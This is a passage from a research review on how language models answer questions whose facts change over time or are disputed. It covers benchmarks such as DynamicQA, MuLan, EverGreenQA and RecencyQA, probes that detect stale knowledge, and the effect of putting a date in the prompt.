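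Fierro, Garneau and colleagues (2024), in *MuLan*, reached the opposite conclusion. They expected models to store changeable facts differently from permanent ones, making the changeable facts easier to update, and their results for six models matched this expectation. They used an artificial prompt of the form "Imagine that the director of X is Y. Then the director of X is" and counted an update as successful if the model completed the sentence with Y. They tested each model only on facts it had already answered correctly with high confidence.

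In *Temporal Conflicts in LLMs*, Dey, Ounis and colleagues (2026) reran both studies and then applied each study's method to the other's questions. These are their results for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat model.

| Method | Questions | New answer adopted, stable facts | New answer adopted, changing facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DynamicQA | DynamicQA | 73% | 58% |
| DynamicQA | MuLan | 70% | 80% |
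| MuLan | MuLan | 39% | 52% |
| MuLan | DynamicQA | 44% | 27% |

For this model, whether changing facts are easier or harder to update depends on the questions, not the method. MuLan's are easier under both methods, and DynamicQA's are harder under both. The other models mostly fit this pattern, although the base version of Llama 2 scored almost the same on DynamicQA's two groups with MuLan's method (55% and 56%).

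The most likely explanation is the way DynamicQA identifies changing facts. Its static and temporal questions use the same relations, including "Who was the director of [X]?", but a finished film doesn't get a new director. Dey and colleagues found that 1,369 of the 2,495 temporal facts had just two edits, the minimum for that label, and such edits may be corrections or changes of wording. MuLan instead uses relations whose values do change. The number of edits may also partly reflect fame, since popular subjects attract more editors. Earlier studies found that models make less use of supplied text when a fact is popular, which could explain why DynamicQA's heavily edited facts were harder to update.

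The reproduction's accuracy results were also mixed. On MuLan's questions, all the models did worse on changing facts. Llama 2 Chat, for example, scored 47 out of 100 on permanent facts with one answer and 28 on changing facts, using a measure that gives partial credit for overlapping words. On DynamicQA's questions, tested with MuLan's method, only two of four models did worse on temporal facts, and all four were slightly more confident about them.

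With DynamicQA's own method, all the models were less accurate on temporal facts. Dey and colleagues corrected an error in the original code, which compared answers given without a passage to both the right answer and the wrong replacement. The correction raised the accuracy scores for those answers by two-thirds or more, but temporal facts were still harder.

MuLan's conclusion may not hold for every model size. Dey and colleagues tested Google's Gemma 3 in three sizes on MuLan, and only the 4-billion-parameter version updated changing facts more readily than permanent ones. They report the reverse for the 1-billion and 12-billion versions, but those differences are less than one percentage point, so it is safer to treat them as no difference.

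None of this establishes that competition between answers causes errors. Lower accuracy on changing facts could equally come from missing or rare text. Dey and colleagues tested the more direct prediction, that answers to temporal and disputable questions would vary more, and found no consistent trend.

Elbadry and colleagues found better evidence that models store several answers. They compared pairs of questions that differed only in the year, such as 2016 and 2024, and had different holders as the correct answers. The model answered the first question correctly and favored another holder in the second. The researchers then copied some of the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt, from the first question into the second. At the most effective point, this restored 86% to 106% of the model's original preference for the first holder. The models had evidently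 learned about more than one holder, and the year in the question affected which one they favored.

Such a model can still choose the wrong answer. Even for facts that had not changed since the cutoff, each of the six models gave between 130 and 545 answers that named a holder from the wrong period.

### A model can't tell how much time has passed

If a closed-book model isn't told the date, it receives the same input for "Who is the mayor?" a week after its training cutoff as it does three years after. *RAG or Learning?* points out that a fixed snapshot of the world leads to outdated answers and inconsistent reasoning about time. Developers could keep training the model on new text, but *LLMLagBench* notes that this can damage what the model learned earlier, and that major updates are rare.

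A model that doesn't know the current date can't estimate how likely an answer is to be out of date. Suppose a city has a 30% chance of getting a new mayor each year. The chance that the mayor at the model's training cutoff is still in office is about 84% after six months, 70% after one year and 49% after two. Whether the model should answer or abstain therefore depends on how much time has passed since the cutoff, which it can work out if the prompt includes the date.

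A model might still contain some internal sign that a fact is likely to be out of date. Elbadry and colleagues looked for one using 3,511 queries about 1,342 facts. The queries cover four relations (head of government, head coach, chair of an organization and owner of a company) and the years 2010 to 2026. The reference answers come from a 27 April 2026 copy of Wikidata. They tested six models with 2 to 9 billion parameters and cutoffs from September 2022 to June 2024. Every query names a year, so these models did have a date to work with.

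The researchers matched each answer against a list of the post's past and present holders. They divided stale answers into two categories. "Stale recall" covers only people who had left the post before the model's cutoff, and the other category covers the person who held it at the cutoff and has since left. An answer that matches nobody on the list is a confabulation. The table shows the wrong answers about facts that had changed since each model's cutoff.

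| Model | Cutoff | Named someone who had left before the cutoff | Named the holder at the cutoff | Confabulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Sep 2022 | 190 | 165 | 864 |
| Mistral 7B | Sep 2023 | 58 | 46 | 395 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Dec 2023 | 76 | 81 | 332 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Jun 2024 | 18 | 19 | 226 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Jun 2024 | 71 | 56 | 135 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Jun 2024 | 41 | 29 | 187 |

Confabulations outnumber stale answers in every model, by more than two to one overall, so failure to update old facts seems to account for only a minority of errors on changed facts. Many of these questions are obscure, and even on facts that had not changed, each model gave only 261 to 763 correct answers and far more wrong ones. Small models often seem to have learned no correct holder, current or former.

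Of the six models, Gemma 2 9B answered the most questions correctly, and it also had the largest share of stale answers among its errors on changed facts, at 48%. We would expect this if learning more facts replaces invented answers with stale ones, but six models are too few to establish a trend. If the pattern holds, stale answers would make up a larger share of errors in today's much larger models.

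#### Does confidence reveal a stale answer?

Elbadry and colleagues measured confidence by entropy, which is low when a model puts most of its probability on one continuation and high when the probability is spread over many. Average entropy was 1.12 for correct answers about unchanged facts, 1.99 for stale recall and 2.93 for confabulations. A filter that flagged answers with entropy above the 80th percentile missed 55% of the stale recalls on average, and between 37% and 72% depending on the model.

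About 31% of stale recalls were more confident than the median correct answer. If stale and correct answers were equally confident, that figure would be 50%, so confidence helps somewhat in identifying stale answers, but not enough to rely on. Asking the question several times doesn't help much either, because a model tends to repeat the same outdated name, which then passes a consistency check.

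The paper's stronger claim, that confidence measures are no better than chance, refers to a different task. The aim there was to distinguish facts that had changed since the cutoff from facts that had not, regardless of what the model answered. The researchers scored this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen changed fact gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unchanged one. Chance is 0.5, and the measures based on a model's output averaged between 0.49 and 0.54. Low confidence may have failed to single out the changed facts because the models were also wrong, and probably unsure, about many unchanged ones.

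All of these measures use probabilities or repeated samples. None involves asking the model to state its confidence in words, so the results don't show whether a model would say that its answer might be out of date.

#### Do internal signals reveal it?

The activations were more informative. Elbadry and colleagues trained a linear probe, a classifier that computes a weighted sum of a model's activations, to recognize facts that had changed since the cutoff. It reached an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.95 on facts held out from training. Another probe separated stale recall from confabulation with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.995, although the Qwen result rests on only 18 stale recalls in the whole dataset.

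A probe could use the year in the question as a shortcut, because only questions about years after the cutoff can involve a changed fact. The researchers therefore trained and tested the probe only on questions about those years, which lowered its AUROC by 0.07 on average.

A model can't contain information about a handover that happened after its training text ended, so the probe must be picking up something correlated with later change. This could be the type of post, if football coaches lose their jobs more often than companies change owners. Elbadry and colleagues favor another explanation, that the probe detects how strongly other possible holders compete with the model's answer.

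To rule out simpler explanations, the researchers gave identical questions to pairs of models whose cutoffs fell on either side of a change. In 97.5% to 99.8% of comparisons, the probe score was higher for the model with the earlier cutoff, as expected. This is good evidence against explanations based only on the type of post. But each model has its own probe, so the comparison changes the probe as well as the model. If each probe had learned which years come after its own model's cutoff, the results could look similar. The restriction on years makes that less likely but doesn't clearly rule it out.

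Whatever the signal is, the models make little use of it when they answer. Removing it from the activations changed none of 300 answers from Llama 2 and fewer than 10% of answers from three other models. Amplifying it had more effect, lowering the outdated name's score in the five models tested, while the current holder's score rose or stayed about the same.

A developer could in principle use such a probe to decide when a model should search for newer text, though *HOH* (Ouyang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) studies how outdated documents can mislead a model that searches. People who use a chatbot through a website have no access to its activations. The experiments tested models only up to 9 billion parameters, so the same signal may not exist in the largest current models.

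### Which mechanisms apply to which questions

All of these mechanisms can contribute when a new value has replaced an old one. For a famous post, the main problems are probably the amount of older text and the unknown time since the cutoff. For an obscure one, the training text may hardly mention the new holder, or any holder, so the model is more likely to confabulate. The evidence is best for the effect of older text, because Cheng and colleagues could compare the models with the documents in their training data.

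Events whose facts are not yet established are different because there may be no older answer to repeat. For example, nothing written before the arson attack in Golders Green identified who carried it out. If such an event happens shortly before a model's cutoff, the training text may contain only a few early reports, some wrong or contradictory. Rarity and competition between answers could then both cause errors. If it happens after the cutoff, the model has no information about it, and grading that gives no credit for "I don't know" encourages guessing. Training text also can't show whether an investigation it describes as open has since finished. These explanations are inferences, since DynamicQA, MuLan and Elbadry and colleagues' dataset have no separate category for such events.

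Competition between answers is the most plausible mechanism for errors on disputed questions. In Dey and colleagues' rerun of DynamicQA, Llama 2 Chat adopted the answer in the passage for 51% of disputable questions, compared with 73% of static ones. However, they left disputable questions out when they exchanged the two datasets, so this result hasn't been through the test that undermined the result for temporal facts. An imbalance in the training text could also matter, but it would lead a model to present the more common view as settled, making its answer one-sided but not necessarily outdated. Kalai and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply, because it requires a single correct answer. The time since the cutoff matters little unless the facts behind the dispute are also changing.

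## How are test questions tagged as historical, current or disputed?

DynamicQA identified changing facts by counting Wikidata edits, a method that proved doubtful. Other evaluators have people or language models judge each question. These evaluators record different things, and a tag like "historical" doesn't mean the same in every test.

### Rules, annotators and agreement

Evaluators first write a rule, such as "changeable if the answer is likely to change within ten years". Human or model annotators then apply it to each question. If the rule is clear, two annotators working separately should mostly choose the same tag.

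The percentage of matching tags can be misleading, because some tags match by luck. Suppose two annotators each tag 90% of questions as stable, but do so at random. They would still agree on 82% of the questions (81% that both call stable and 1% that both call changeable). Researchers often correct for this with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance gives 0. If these annotators agreed on 85% of the questions, kappa would be only 0.17.

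Wrong tags also distort accuracy scores. Suppose a model gets 70% of stable questions and 20% of changing ones right, with equal numbers of each. If annotators mistag a random fifth of each group, the measured scores become 60% and 30%, and the gap shrinks from 50 points to 30. Errors that aren't random can make the gap look wider than it is, for example if annotators tend to tag difficult questions as changing.

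### EverGreenQA: stable or changeable

The simplest kind of temporal tag has two values. In *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?*, Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025) sort questions into "evergreen" (stable) and "mutable" (changeable). Their dataset, EverGreenQA, comes mostly from real questions that people asked an AI chat assistant during internal testing. Trained linguists tagged the questions and wrote the reference answers. Most of the real questions were mutable, so the researchers had GPT-4.1 write another 1,449 to balance the set, and the linguists checked those too. The final set has 4,757 questions, which GPT-4.1 translated from Russian into English and from English into French, German, Hebrew, Arabic and Chinese.

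The main rule is that a fact usually counts as established if it has not changed for 20 to 30 years. The linguists could shorten or lengthen this by subject. In astronomy, for example, the record for the largest known star changed quite recently, while nobody expects to discover a new largest lake. There are also four criteria for the question itself:

- It refers to something extremely unlikely to change over decades or centuries.
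- It has no time words such as "current", "last", "next" or "in [year]".
- It avoids titles, roles and superlatives that apply to living people or existing organizations.
- It doesn't depend on trends or popularity.

The first criterion is about the world and the others are mostly about wording, so they can conflict. "In what year was the last eruption of Mount Vesuvius?" contains "last", but the paper treats it as evergreen, presumably because the volcano has been quiet since 1944. The paper lists "What year was the last solar eclipse?" as mutable. "Who was recognized as the best actor in 2024?" also counts as evergreen, although it names a year. That label seems right because naming the year fixes the answer, but it contradicts the written criterion.

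Some tags depend on how much detail an answer has to include. The paper gives "Who is Messi?" as one example of an evergreen question. The answer "An Argentine footballer" will remain correct, but an answer that names his club may become outdated.

Pletenev and colleagues say that the linguists consulted a team lead at each stage, but they don't report how often two linguists independently chose the same tag. We therefore can't calculate a kappa for the dataset.

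#### The classifier

The researchers used these tags to train EG-E5, a small model that predicts whether a question is evergreen. They scored it by weighted F1. For each label, F1 combines the share of questions given the label that deserve it with the share of deserving questions that get it, and the weighted score averages the labels by how common they are. EG-E5 averaged 0.91 across the seven languages. Llama 3.1 70B, given ten worked examples in its prompt, averaged 0.88, and GPT-4.1 averaged 0.81, only 0.17 above the random baseline of 0.64.

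When the researchers retrained the classifier without using FreshQA for tuning, it scored 0.84 on the English FreshQA questions. Some of the drop may be due to a different definition of what counts as changing.

EG-E5 makes errors on questions with superlatives. It labeled "What is the biggest star in the sky?" evergreen and "What is the oldest currency?" mutable, but the linguists judged both labels wrong. It also wrongly labeled questions about how many works Stephen King has written as evergreen. Tagging such questions correctly requires knowing whether the person is still alive, which the question doesn't reveal.

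#### What it found in older benchmarks

Pletenev and colleagues ran EG-E5 on six established question sets, whose users often assume that the answers don't change. On average, EG-E5 tagged about 10% of the questions as mutable. The researchers also had an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model answer the questions without looking anything up. The table leaves out the sixth set, 2WikiMultihopQA, because only 0.1% of its questions were mutable.

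| Question set | Tagged mutable | Accuracy, evergreen | Accuracy, mutable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 18% | 40% | 34% |
| MuSiQue | 17% | 11% | 8% |
| SQuAD | 12% | 17% | 17% |
| HotpotQA | 10% | 37% | 28% |
| TriviaQA | 6% | 66% | 58% |

The model scored 3 to 9 points higher on evergreen questions in four of these five sets, and almost the same on both groups in SQuAD. These gaps are far smaller than those on FreshQA. The model's knowledge may not be their only cause, because some of the old reference answers are out of date, and a model that gives the current answer is marked wrong.

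The shares in the table are estimates from a classifier, EG-E5, which in its own test labeled evergreen questions mutable twice as often as it labeled mutable questions evergreen. When nearly all questions in a set are stable, even a low rate of false alarms can inflate the mutable share. For example, if 6% of questions were mutable, and the classifier caught 90% of those but also flagged 5% of the stable ones, it would label about 10% of the set mutable.

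Whether a question is evergreen is also a poor predictor, by itself, of whether a model will answer it correctly. The evergreen probability alone had an AUROC between 0.47 and 0.52 on the six sets, which is about chance. Many stable facts are obscure, and small models get those wrong too. Adding the evergreen probability to measures of the model's uncertainty did often improve predictions slightly, and Pletenev and colleagues call it a strong signal.

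The tags were better at predicting when a chatbot would look something up. In May 2025 the researchers put 400 of their questions to GPT-4o through its website and noted when it searched. Its decisions correlated at 0.77 with the linguists' tags, while the uncertainty of other models on the same questions had correlations of only 0.20 to 0.36.

### RecencyQA: how often, and does the rate vary?

*How often do Answers Change?* sorts questions into twelve classes by how soon the answer is likely to change: an hour, a few hours, a day, a few days, a week, a few weeks, a month, a few months, a year, a few years, many years and never. These classes separate the price of a share from the height of the world's tallest building, which a two-way tag puts in the same group.

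A second tag, which the paper calls stationarity, records whether that rate depends on circumstances. "Who is leading the Olympic medal table?" is non-stationary, because the answer can change by the hour during the Games but doesn't change between them. "When is the World Technology Summit held?" is stationary, because the answer changes once every year.

The researchers applied both tags to questions from FreshQA and two other datasets, plus questions that a model wrote about real events. Language models also did the tagging:

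1. Llama 3.3 70B chose one of the twelve classes for each question, 13 separate times. Its most frequent choice became the recency tag.
2. GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 voted on whether the question was stationary.
3. The researchers compared the vote with Llama's 13 choices. If the choices varied, the question became non-stationary, even if the three models had voted otherwise. If all 13 were the same but the vote was non-stationary, they dropped the question.
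4. Llama wrote a short context for each question, describing a situation in which a particular recency tag would apply.

The third step removed 860 of 4,891 questions and left 2,910 stationary and 1,121 non-stationary ones.

The procedure has two weaknesses. Thirteen choices among 12 classes guarantee only that some class gets at least two votes, not that one gets a majority, as the paper says. Llama could choose "a year" six times, "a few years" six times and "never" once. The bigger problem is that the third step treats variation in Llama's answers as a property of the question. If Llama sometimes answers that a company changes its logo every few years and sometimes that it does so after many years, the question is tagged non-stationary, although nothing about the logo's rate of change depends on circumstances.

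#### How well people agreed with the tags

Six graduate students checked 240 questions, with three students tagging each one. Their majority choice matched the recency tag for 76% of questions, or 81% if neighboring classes also count as matches. It matched the stationarity tag for 78%.

The sample was balanced between stationary and non-stationary questions, so about half of those tags would have matched by chance. If the balance was exactly even, 78% agreement corresponds to a kappa of 0.56, which is usually considered moderate. The recency figure is stronger, since chance agreement among twelve equally common classes is only 8%. But the students read contexts that Llama had written to suggest a particular tag, so they might have agreed less if they had seen only the questions. The paper doesn't report how often the students agreed with each other.

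#### Whether models can predict the tags

The researchers then asked six other models to choose a recency class from the question alone. Gemma 3 27B did best, matching the dataset's tag for 52% of questions when its prompt included examples. Qwen 2.5 72B reached 50%. Some smaller models did very poorly with the same kind of prompt, and Llama 3 8B matched only 3%, which is worse than random guessing. When the researchers also counted neighboring classes as correct, the two best models scored 78% to 79%.

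A Llama model supplied the "correct" tags, so these scores measure agreement with Llama, and a model could lose points for choosing a better tag than Llama did. Comparing scores between kinds of question is probably more informative. Gemma matched 56% of the tags on stationary questions and 42% on non-stationary ones. Adding the context raised the non-stationary score to 49% and left the stationary score unchanged.

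In the hardest test, Gemma tagged each non-stationary question twice, with contexts that called for different tags. It chose the right tag 47% of the time for one context and 45% for the other, but got both right for only 15% of questions. If the two results were independent, that figure would be about 21%. This suggests that Gemma often chose the same tag for both contexts.

### What "historical" and "current" mean in political tests

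Neither dataset has a tag for disagreement. Sorting political and civic prompts into "historical" questions and "current debates" would combine time and disagreement in a single tag. No published question set appears to use exactly these two labels, but several studies make similar divisions, each on a different basis.

In *Argument Collapse*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026) filtered questions from two collections of public debates by speed of change, so that differences in knowledge of recent events wouldn't affect their comparison of essays by people and by models. Two models tagged each question with one of FreshQA's three speeds, and the researchers kept only the questions that neither model tagged "fast-changing".

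*Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) groups political claims by the year of the fact-check and finds that model performance was largely stable across years. Giving the model relevant information mattered much more. DeepSeek-V3 classified 26% of 6,137 claims correctly without this information and about 85% with it.

*Benchmarking LLMs for Political Science* (2025) divides United Nations material at GPT-4o's training cutoff, October 2023. When GPT-4o simulated countries' votes, its balanced accuracy, which gives each type of vote equal weight, fell from 0.68 before the cutoff to 0.53 after it. When it predicted whether draft resolutions would pass, its accuracy stayed high both before and after the cutoff. A vote from November 2023 will always count as unseen in this scheme, but only for models with that cutoff.

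A fourth approach is to tag questions by whether their answers are expected to change. For the 2024 US election, MIT CSAIL's *Peering inside political AI* included questions that were expected to get stable answers regardless of events outside the models.

A "historical" question could be one whose answer changes slowly, one about an old claim, one from before a model's cutoff, or one whose answer researchers expect to stay the same. People may disagree about the answer in any of these cases, though it is easy to assume that a historical question is settled. AIRI, a research institute where several of EverGreenQA's creators work, gives historical facts as an example of evergreen questions that models can often answer without looking anything up.

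### Change and dispute are separate

The debates in *Argument Collapse* are good evidence that people can disagree about questions whose answers don't change quickly. After the researchers removed the fast-changing questions, 97 of the remaining *New York Times* debates had two clear sides. About 50% of the human essays in those debates supported the proposition, 43% opposed it and the rest were neutral. The newspaper invited writers in order to have a debate, so these figures don't measure how divided informed people are.

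The filter is also hard to apply to such questions. FreshQA's rule is based on how often the answer changes, but one of the debates was about whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness. Nobody can say how often that answer changes without first deciding whose answer to use.

If we record whether an answer changes over time separately from whether it is disputed, we get four combinations. This division is our own analysis rather than a published scheme, and we invented the prompts to illustrate it.

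| | Informed sources agree | Informed sources disagree |
|---|---|---|
| **Stable** | "In what year did the UK vote to leave the European Union?" | "Did the atomic bombings cause Japan to surrender in 1945?" |
| **Unstable** | "Who is the prime minister of the UK?" | "Are the safeguards in the assisted dying bill strict enough?", asked while Parliament is amending the bill |

The two undisputed questions each need a single answer. A model asked about the Japanese surrender should give the main explanations, including the Soviet Union's entry into the war. The assisted dying question needs a recent source for what the bill currently says and an account of who considers the bill strict enough.

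A fact that nobody has established yet, such as who carried out an attack last night, also belongs in the unstable row. Contradictory early reports don't by themselves make it disputed.

Test questions can be historical or current, and debated or settled, but the labels "historical" and "current debate" fit only two of these four combinations well. Neither label suits the question about Japan's surrender, which is historical but still debated, or the one about the prime minister's name, which is current but settled. An evaluator with only these two labels must mislabel both questions or leave them out.

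This can produce an accuracy gap unrelated to time. Suppose a model gives acceptable answers to 90% of undisputed questions and 60% of disputed ones, regardless of whether the facts are changing. If a fifth of the "historical" questions and all of the "current debate" questions are disputed, the model scores 84% on the first group and 60% on the second. A reader could easily attribute the 24-point difference to the training cutoff, even though whether the facts were changing had no effect on the scores.

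### Past events can remain contested

*Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (Ortu, Yook and colleagues, 2026) tested models only on events that have two competing accounts. It covers 500 events from 45 countries and regions, each with a factual account based on mainstream scholarship and a revisionist one that a government or ideological movement has promoted. In the Kyshtym nuclear accident of 1957, for example, a waste tank exploded and contaminated villages in the Urals, but Soviet officials said nothing or called it a small industrial accident.

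About 78% of the events date from before 1991, so most of the facts behind them should count as established under EverGreenQA's test of 20 to 30 years.

The researchers asked about each event in eleven ways, including a plain question and requests for a textbook chapter, a museum label, a social media post and a set of debate arguments. Gemma 3 27B wrote a neutral version of each prompt and a version that pushed for the revisionist account, for instance by asking the model to write from a patriotic perspective or defend a country against false accusations. Three judging models compared each reply with the factual and revisionist accounts, and the majority decided whether it was closer to the factual one. The table shows the percentage of replies judged not closer to the factual account.

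| Model | Neutral prompts | Revisionist prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-3-mini | 10.6% | 83.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.9% | 94.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 21.4% | 96.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 31.6% | 96.9% |

Under neutral prompts, the models rarely endorsed the revisionist account outright, doing so in only 0.8% to 4.2% of the replies that failed the first test. More often, they left out or softened the worst facts, or presented both accounts as equally valid. Social media posts, museum labels, debate arguments and commemorative speeches had the highest failure rates, and fact-checks had some of the lowest.

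The figures for revisionist prompts show that models will write a one-sided account on request, but not what they would say if asked plainly. Even some failures on neutral prompts may be due to the request, because the prompts for debate arguments asked for a balanced case on each side, while the judges still expected the reply to favor the factual account.

The results also varied by country, and the age of the events doesn't explain the variation. Models failed on 38% of neutral replies about Guinea and 11% of those about Germany. Ortu and colleagues suggest that such differences arise partly because some events are less documented in English, a problem similar to that of facts that rarely appear in the training text.

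#### How far to trust the judgments

The judge models often differed in strictness. For GPT-4.1-mini's neutral replies, one rated 8% non-factual and another 28%, so the majority figure of 11.5% depends a lot on which models were used as judges. All three still ranked Grok-3-mini best and Mistral-7B worst.

Five people also judged a sample of 30 replies. Their agreement with each other was 0.56 on Gwet's AC1, a measure similar to kappa but more reliable when most items fall into one category. The models' majority verdict matched the human majority for 86% of the replies, with an AC1 of 0.72. This match is reassuring, but the sample is small, and no professional historian helped write the accounts or judge the replies.

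#### Contested does not always mean disputed

An event counts as disputed here only if informed sources disagree about it. The dataset includes Holocaust denial, where deniers contest the facts but historians don't, so a reply that treated both accounts as equally valid would be wrong. Historians do disagree about what caused Japan's surrender, so a reply that gave only one explanation would be worse than one that presented the competing explanations.

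Ortu and colleagues acknowledge that scholars also dispute many of the contested events. Their dataset has no tag that separates these events from those that only a government or movement disputes. Evaluators who tag a question as disputed should therefore also record who disagrees, so that graders know whether to reward or penalize a balanced answer.

### One prompt on voter ID

The prompt "Do voter ID laws keep eligible people from voting?", asked about the United States, is partly factual because researchers can study turnout, but people also disagree about what counts as keeping someone from voting. The table applies each scheme's rule to this prompt, though real annotators might reasonably choose some of the tags differently.

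| Scheme | Tag | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| FreshQA's speeds | Slow-changing | Laws and research findings change over several years |
| EverGreenQA | Mutable | States have changed these laws within the past 20 to 30 years |
| RecencyQA, recency | A few years | New laws and studies appear at roughly this rate |
| RecencyQA, stationarity | Non-stationary | Before an election, a court ruling can change the rules within weeks |
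| DynamicQA | Disputable | The answer depends partly on viewpoint |
| Historical or current debate | Current debate | Legislators and courts are still arguing about it |
| Change and dispute | Unstable and disputed | The laws are changing, and informed sources disagree about their effects |

The EverGreenQA tag is uncertain because an annotator would call the prompt mutable only if they knew that the laws have been changing. The prompt has no time words, titles, superlatives or references to popularity, so an annotator who relied on its wording could call it evergreen.

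FreshQA excludes controversial questions, so it probably would not have included the prompt. The prompt wouldn't fit Ortu and colleagues' dataset either, because it isn't about a single event with one mainstream account and one revisionist account.

Small changes to the prompt move it to other cells of the four-way table:

- "Which states asked voters for photo ID in November 2020?" is stable, and people can check the answer.
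- "How many states ask voters for photo ID?" has an answer that changes, though sources that define "ask" in the same way should agree on it.
- "Did Wisconsin's photo ID law change the result there in 2016?" concerns a past election, but researchers could go on disagreeing about it for decades.

The topic "voter ID" therefore has no single correct tag, and evaluators need to tag each prompt separately. If they tagged whole topics, they would probably tag all four prompts as "current debate", including the one about November 2020.

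### How tags expire

A tag describes a question when it was tagged, so it can become wrong later even if the annotators made no mistake. This happened with FreshQA's question about the chief executive of X Corp. *How often do Answers Change?* has a similar problem with "Who is the CEO of Twitter?", its example of a question with a slow, steady rate of change. Three people took over the job between November 2021 and June 2023, and the company has since changed its name.

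Some tags also become outdated when a changing fact becomes fixed. "In which movies has Simu Liu acted?" is mutable while he is alive and working. After his death, the list would eventually be complete and the question would become evergreen. Questions about who would win the 2024 US election were open until the result was known, and now have a permanent answer.

EverGreenQA's main test can give the same question a different tag because time has passed. A sporting record set in 2000 had stood for only 10 years in 2010, but for 25 years by 2025, when an annotator could have called it established. If an athlete broke the record a week later, that tag would be wrong.

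Changes in the law could make the recency tag on the voter ID prompt outdated. Suppose a state passes a photo ID law in March, a court suspends it in August, and a higher court is due to rule before the November election. In February, an annotator might reasonably have tagged "Does this state ask voters for photo ID?" as "a few years". In September, "a few weeks" would be more accurate, and after a final ruling the answer might stay the same for many years. The tag "non-stationary" would remain correct throughout, so it is a useful sign that the recency tag may need checking.

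The dispute tag can expire separately. Better studies might bring researchers closer to agreement on whether such laws reduce turnout, even while states keep changing the laws. It is also possible that every state will settle on its rules while the debate about their effects continues.

Evaluators can give each tag an as-of date, as they do for reference answers, and check the tags again when they update the answers. A later user who sees "unstable and disputed, as of October 2026" then knows when someone last made the judgment. A tag based on a training cutoff also needs the name of the model. A United Nations vote from early 2024 came after GPT-4o's cutoff but before GPT-5's, so a question about it would be "unseen" for GPT-4o, while GPT-5 may have seen the answer in training, even if both models were tested on the same day.

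## What happens when a date is written into the prompt?

A date cue is a date or period in the prompt itself, unlike a temporal tag, which only the evaluator sees. A date cue can therefore change both the model's answer and the answer that counts as correct.

### One question in three wordings

The table gives the correct answer to one question in three wordings, before and after Andy Burnham took office on 20 July 2026.

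| Wording | Asked on 1 July 2026 | Asked on 1 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| "Who is the UK prime minister?" | Starmer | Burnham |
| "As of March 2025, who is the UK prime minister?" | Starmer | Starmer |
| "Today is [the date of asking]. Who is the UK prime minister?" | Starmer | Burnham |

Suppose a closed-book model with a September 2025 cutoff answers "Keir Starmer" all six times. It is right four times, and after the handover its answer is correct only when the question includes "as of March 2025". Adding that date to every question in a test could raise a model's accuracy without the model having learned anything, because the questions would be about a period that its training text covers.

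Adding today's date to an undated question doesn't change the correct answer, but it does tell the model how old its knowledge is. The word "today" without a date doesn't provide that information.

### Do models connect facts with the right dates?

A date such as "As of March 2025" helps only if the model can connect a fact with the period when it was true. In *Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, Khodja, Bechet and colleagues (2025) tested 18 models on this with TimeStress, a set of about 2,000 well-known past facts. They compared texts such as "In 2011, who was the president of the USA? Barack Obama" to the same text with 1998 as the year. A model succeeds if it gives "Barack Obama" a higher probability after the correct year. Other comparisons used months or single days.

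The best model won every comparison between correct and incorrect dates for only 11% of the facts (6% in an earlier version of the paper). This is a strict standard. If a fact had 10 correct dates and 70 incorrect ones, and the researchers compared every combination, a model that won 99% of the 700 comparisons would still fail. In the earlier version, the top five models won 72% to 83% of comparisons on average, so they can clearly distinguish correct dates from incorrect ones to some extent.

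Some of the errors are harder to excuse because the incorrect date is far from the correct period. Khodja and colleagues examined the remaining errors on facts where a model was right in at least 95% of comparisons. In 9% of those errors, the distance between the incorrect date and the midpoint of the correct period was at least three times the period's length. For Obama's eight years in office, that would mean preferring a date such as 1985.

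Models were also inconsistent across levels of date precision. Anyone who knows that Obama was president throughout 2011 also knows that he was president in May 2011. But when a model had a perfect record on a fact at one level, such as years, it failed at another level 38% of the time.

TimeStress compares the probabilities of an answer the researchers supply, so it doesn't show which name a model would write. *A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs* (Wallat, Abdallah and colleagues, 2025) graded written answers instead. In one example, a small Mistral model correctly named Nawaz Sharif as prime minister of Pakistan in 1992, then gave the same name for 1970, 1995 and 2010.

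They also took 3,000 questions that ended with a year and changed how each expressed the date. When a phrase like "five years ago" replaced "in 2019", six models lost between 28% and 50% of their correct answers, although all six could do the subtraction. The models lost 40% to 49% when the year was removed, partly because many of the questions then had more than one possible answer. In a follow-up with three of the models, putting the year back at the start of the question raised scores by 55% on average. The questions were about particular years, and a model can't answer them reliably without the year, so this gain doesn't show that the date added knowledge.

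Medical guidelines are a useful test because each revision has a date. If a recommendation changed only once, in 2019, a model's answers should change only once, as the year in the question moves past 2019. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) used a set of 721 questions, *TempoMed-Bench*, and found that answers fluctuated irregularly between neighboring years.

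### Today's date and facts the model has learned

A model that has learned about a change may still give the old answer when a question has no date. On 1 July 2025, Vietnam reduced its 63 provinces to 34. Bình Dương province, for example, became part of Ho Chi Minh City. In *ViAdminShift*, Phan and Nguyen (2026) asked 67 models which province old addresses are in now, and found that at least 20 of them knew about the reform.

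Without a date in the question, 14 of those 20 models named only the new province for at most 11% of the questions. When the researchers added a date that fell after the reform and changed nothing else, the share rose to as much as 100%, depending on the model. Since a date contains no information about provinces, the models must already have learned the new ones.

Where the date appears also matters. Phan and Nguyen tested it in the question and in the system prompt, the instructions that a developer places before the user's first message. When the system prompt gave today's date and reasoning was off, 10 of 12 models still named only the old province for 68% to 100% of addresses. When the question began with an "as of" date and reasoning was on, seven of eight models never named only the old province.

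Those two results differ in reasoning as well as placement, so comparing them exaggerates the effect of placement. But the researchers report that the same date worked better in the question than in the system prompt for most models. This may be because a date in the system prompt is irrelevant to most conversations, so models learn to give it little weight. This part of the study was an afterthought that used 80 addresses and one run per condition, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

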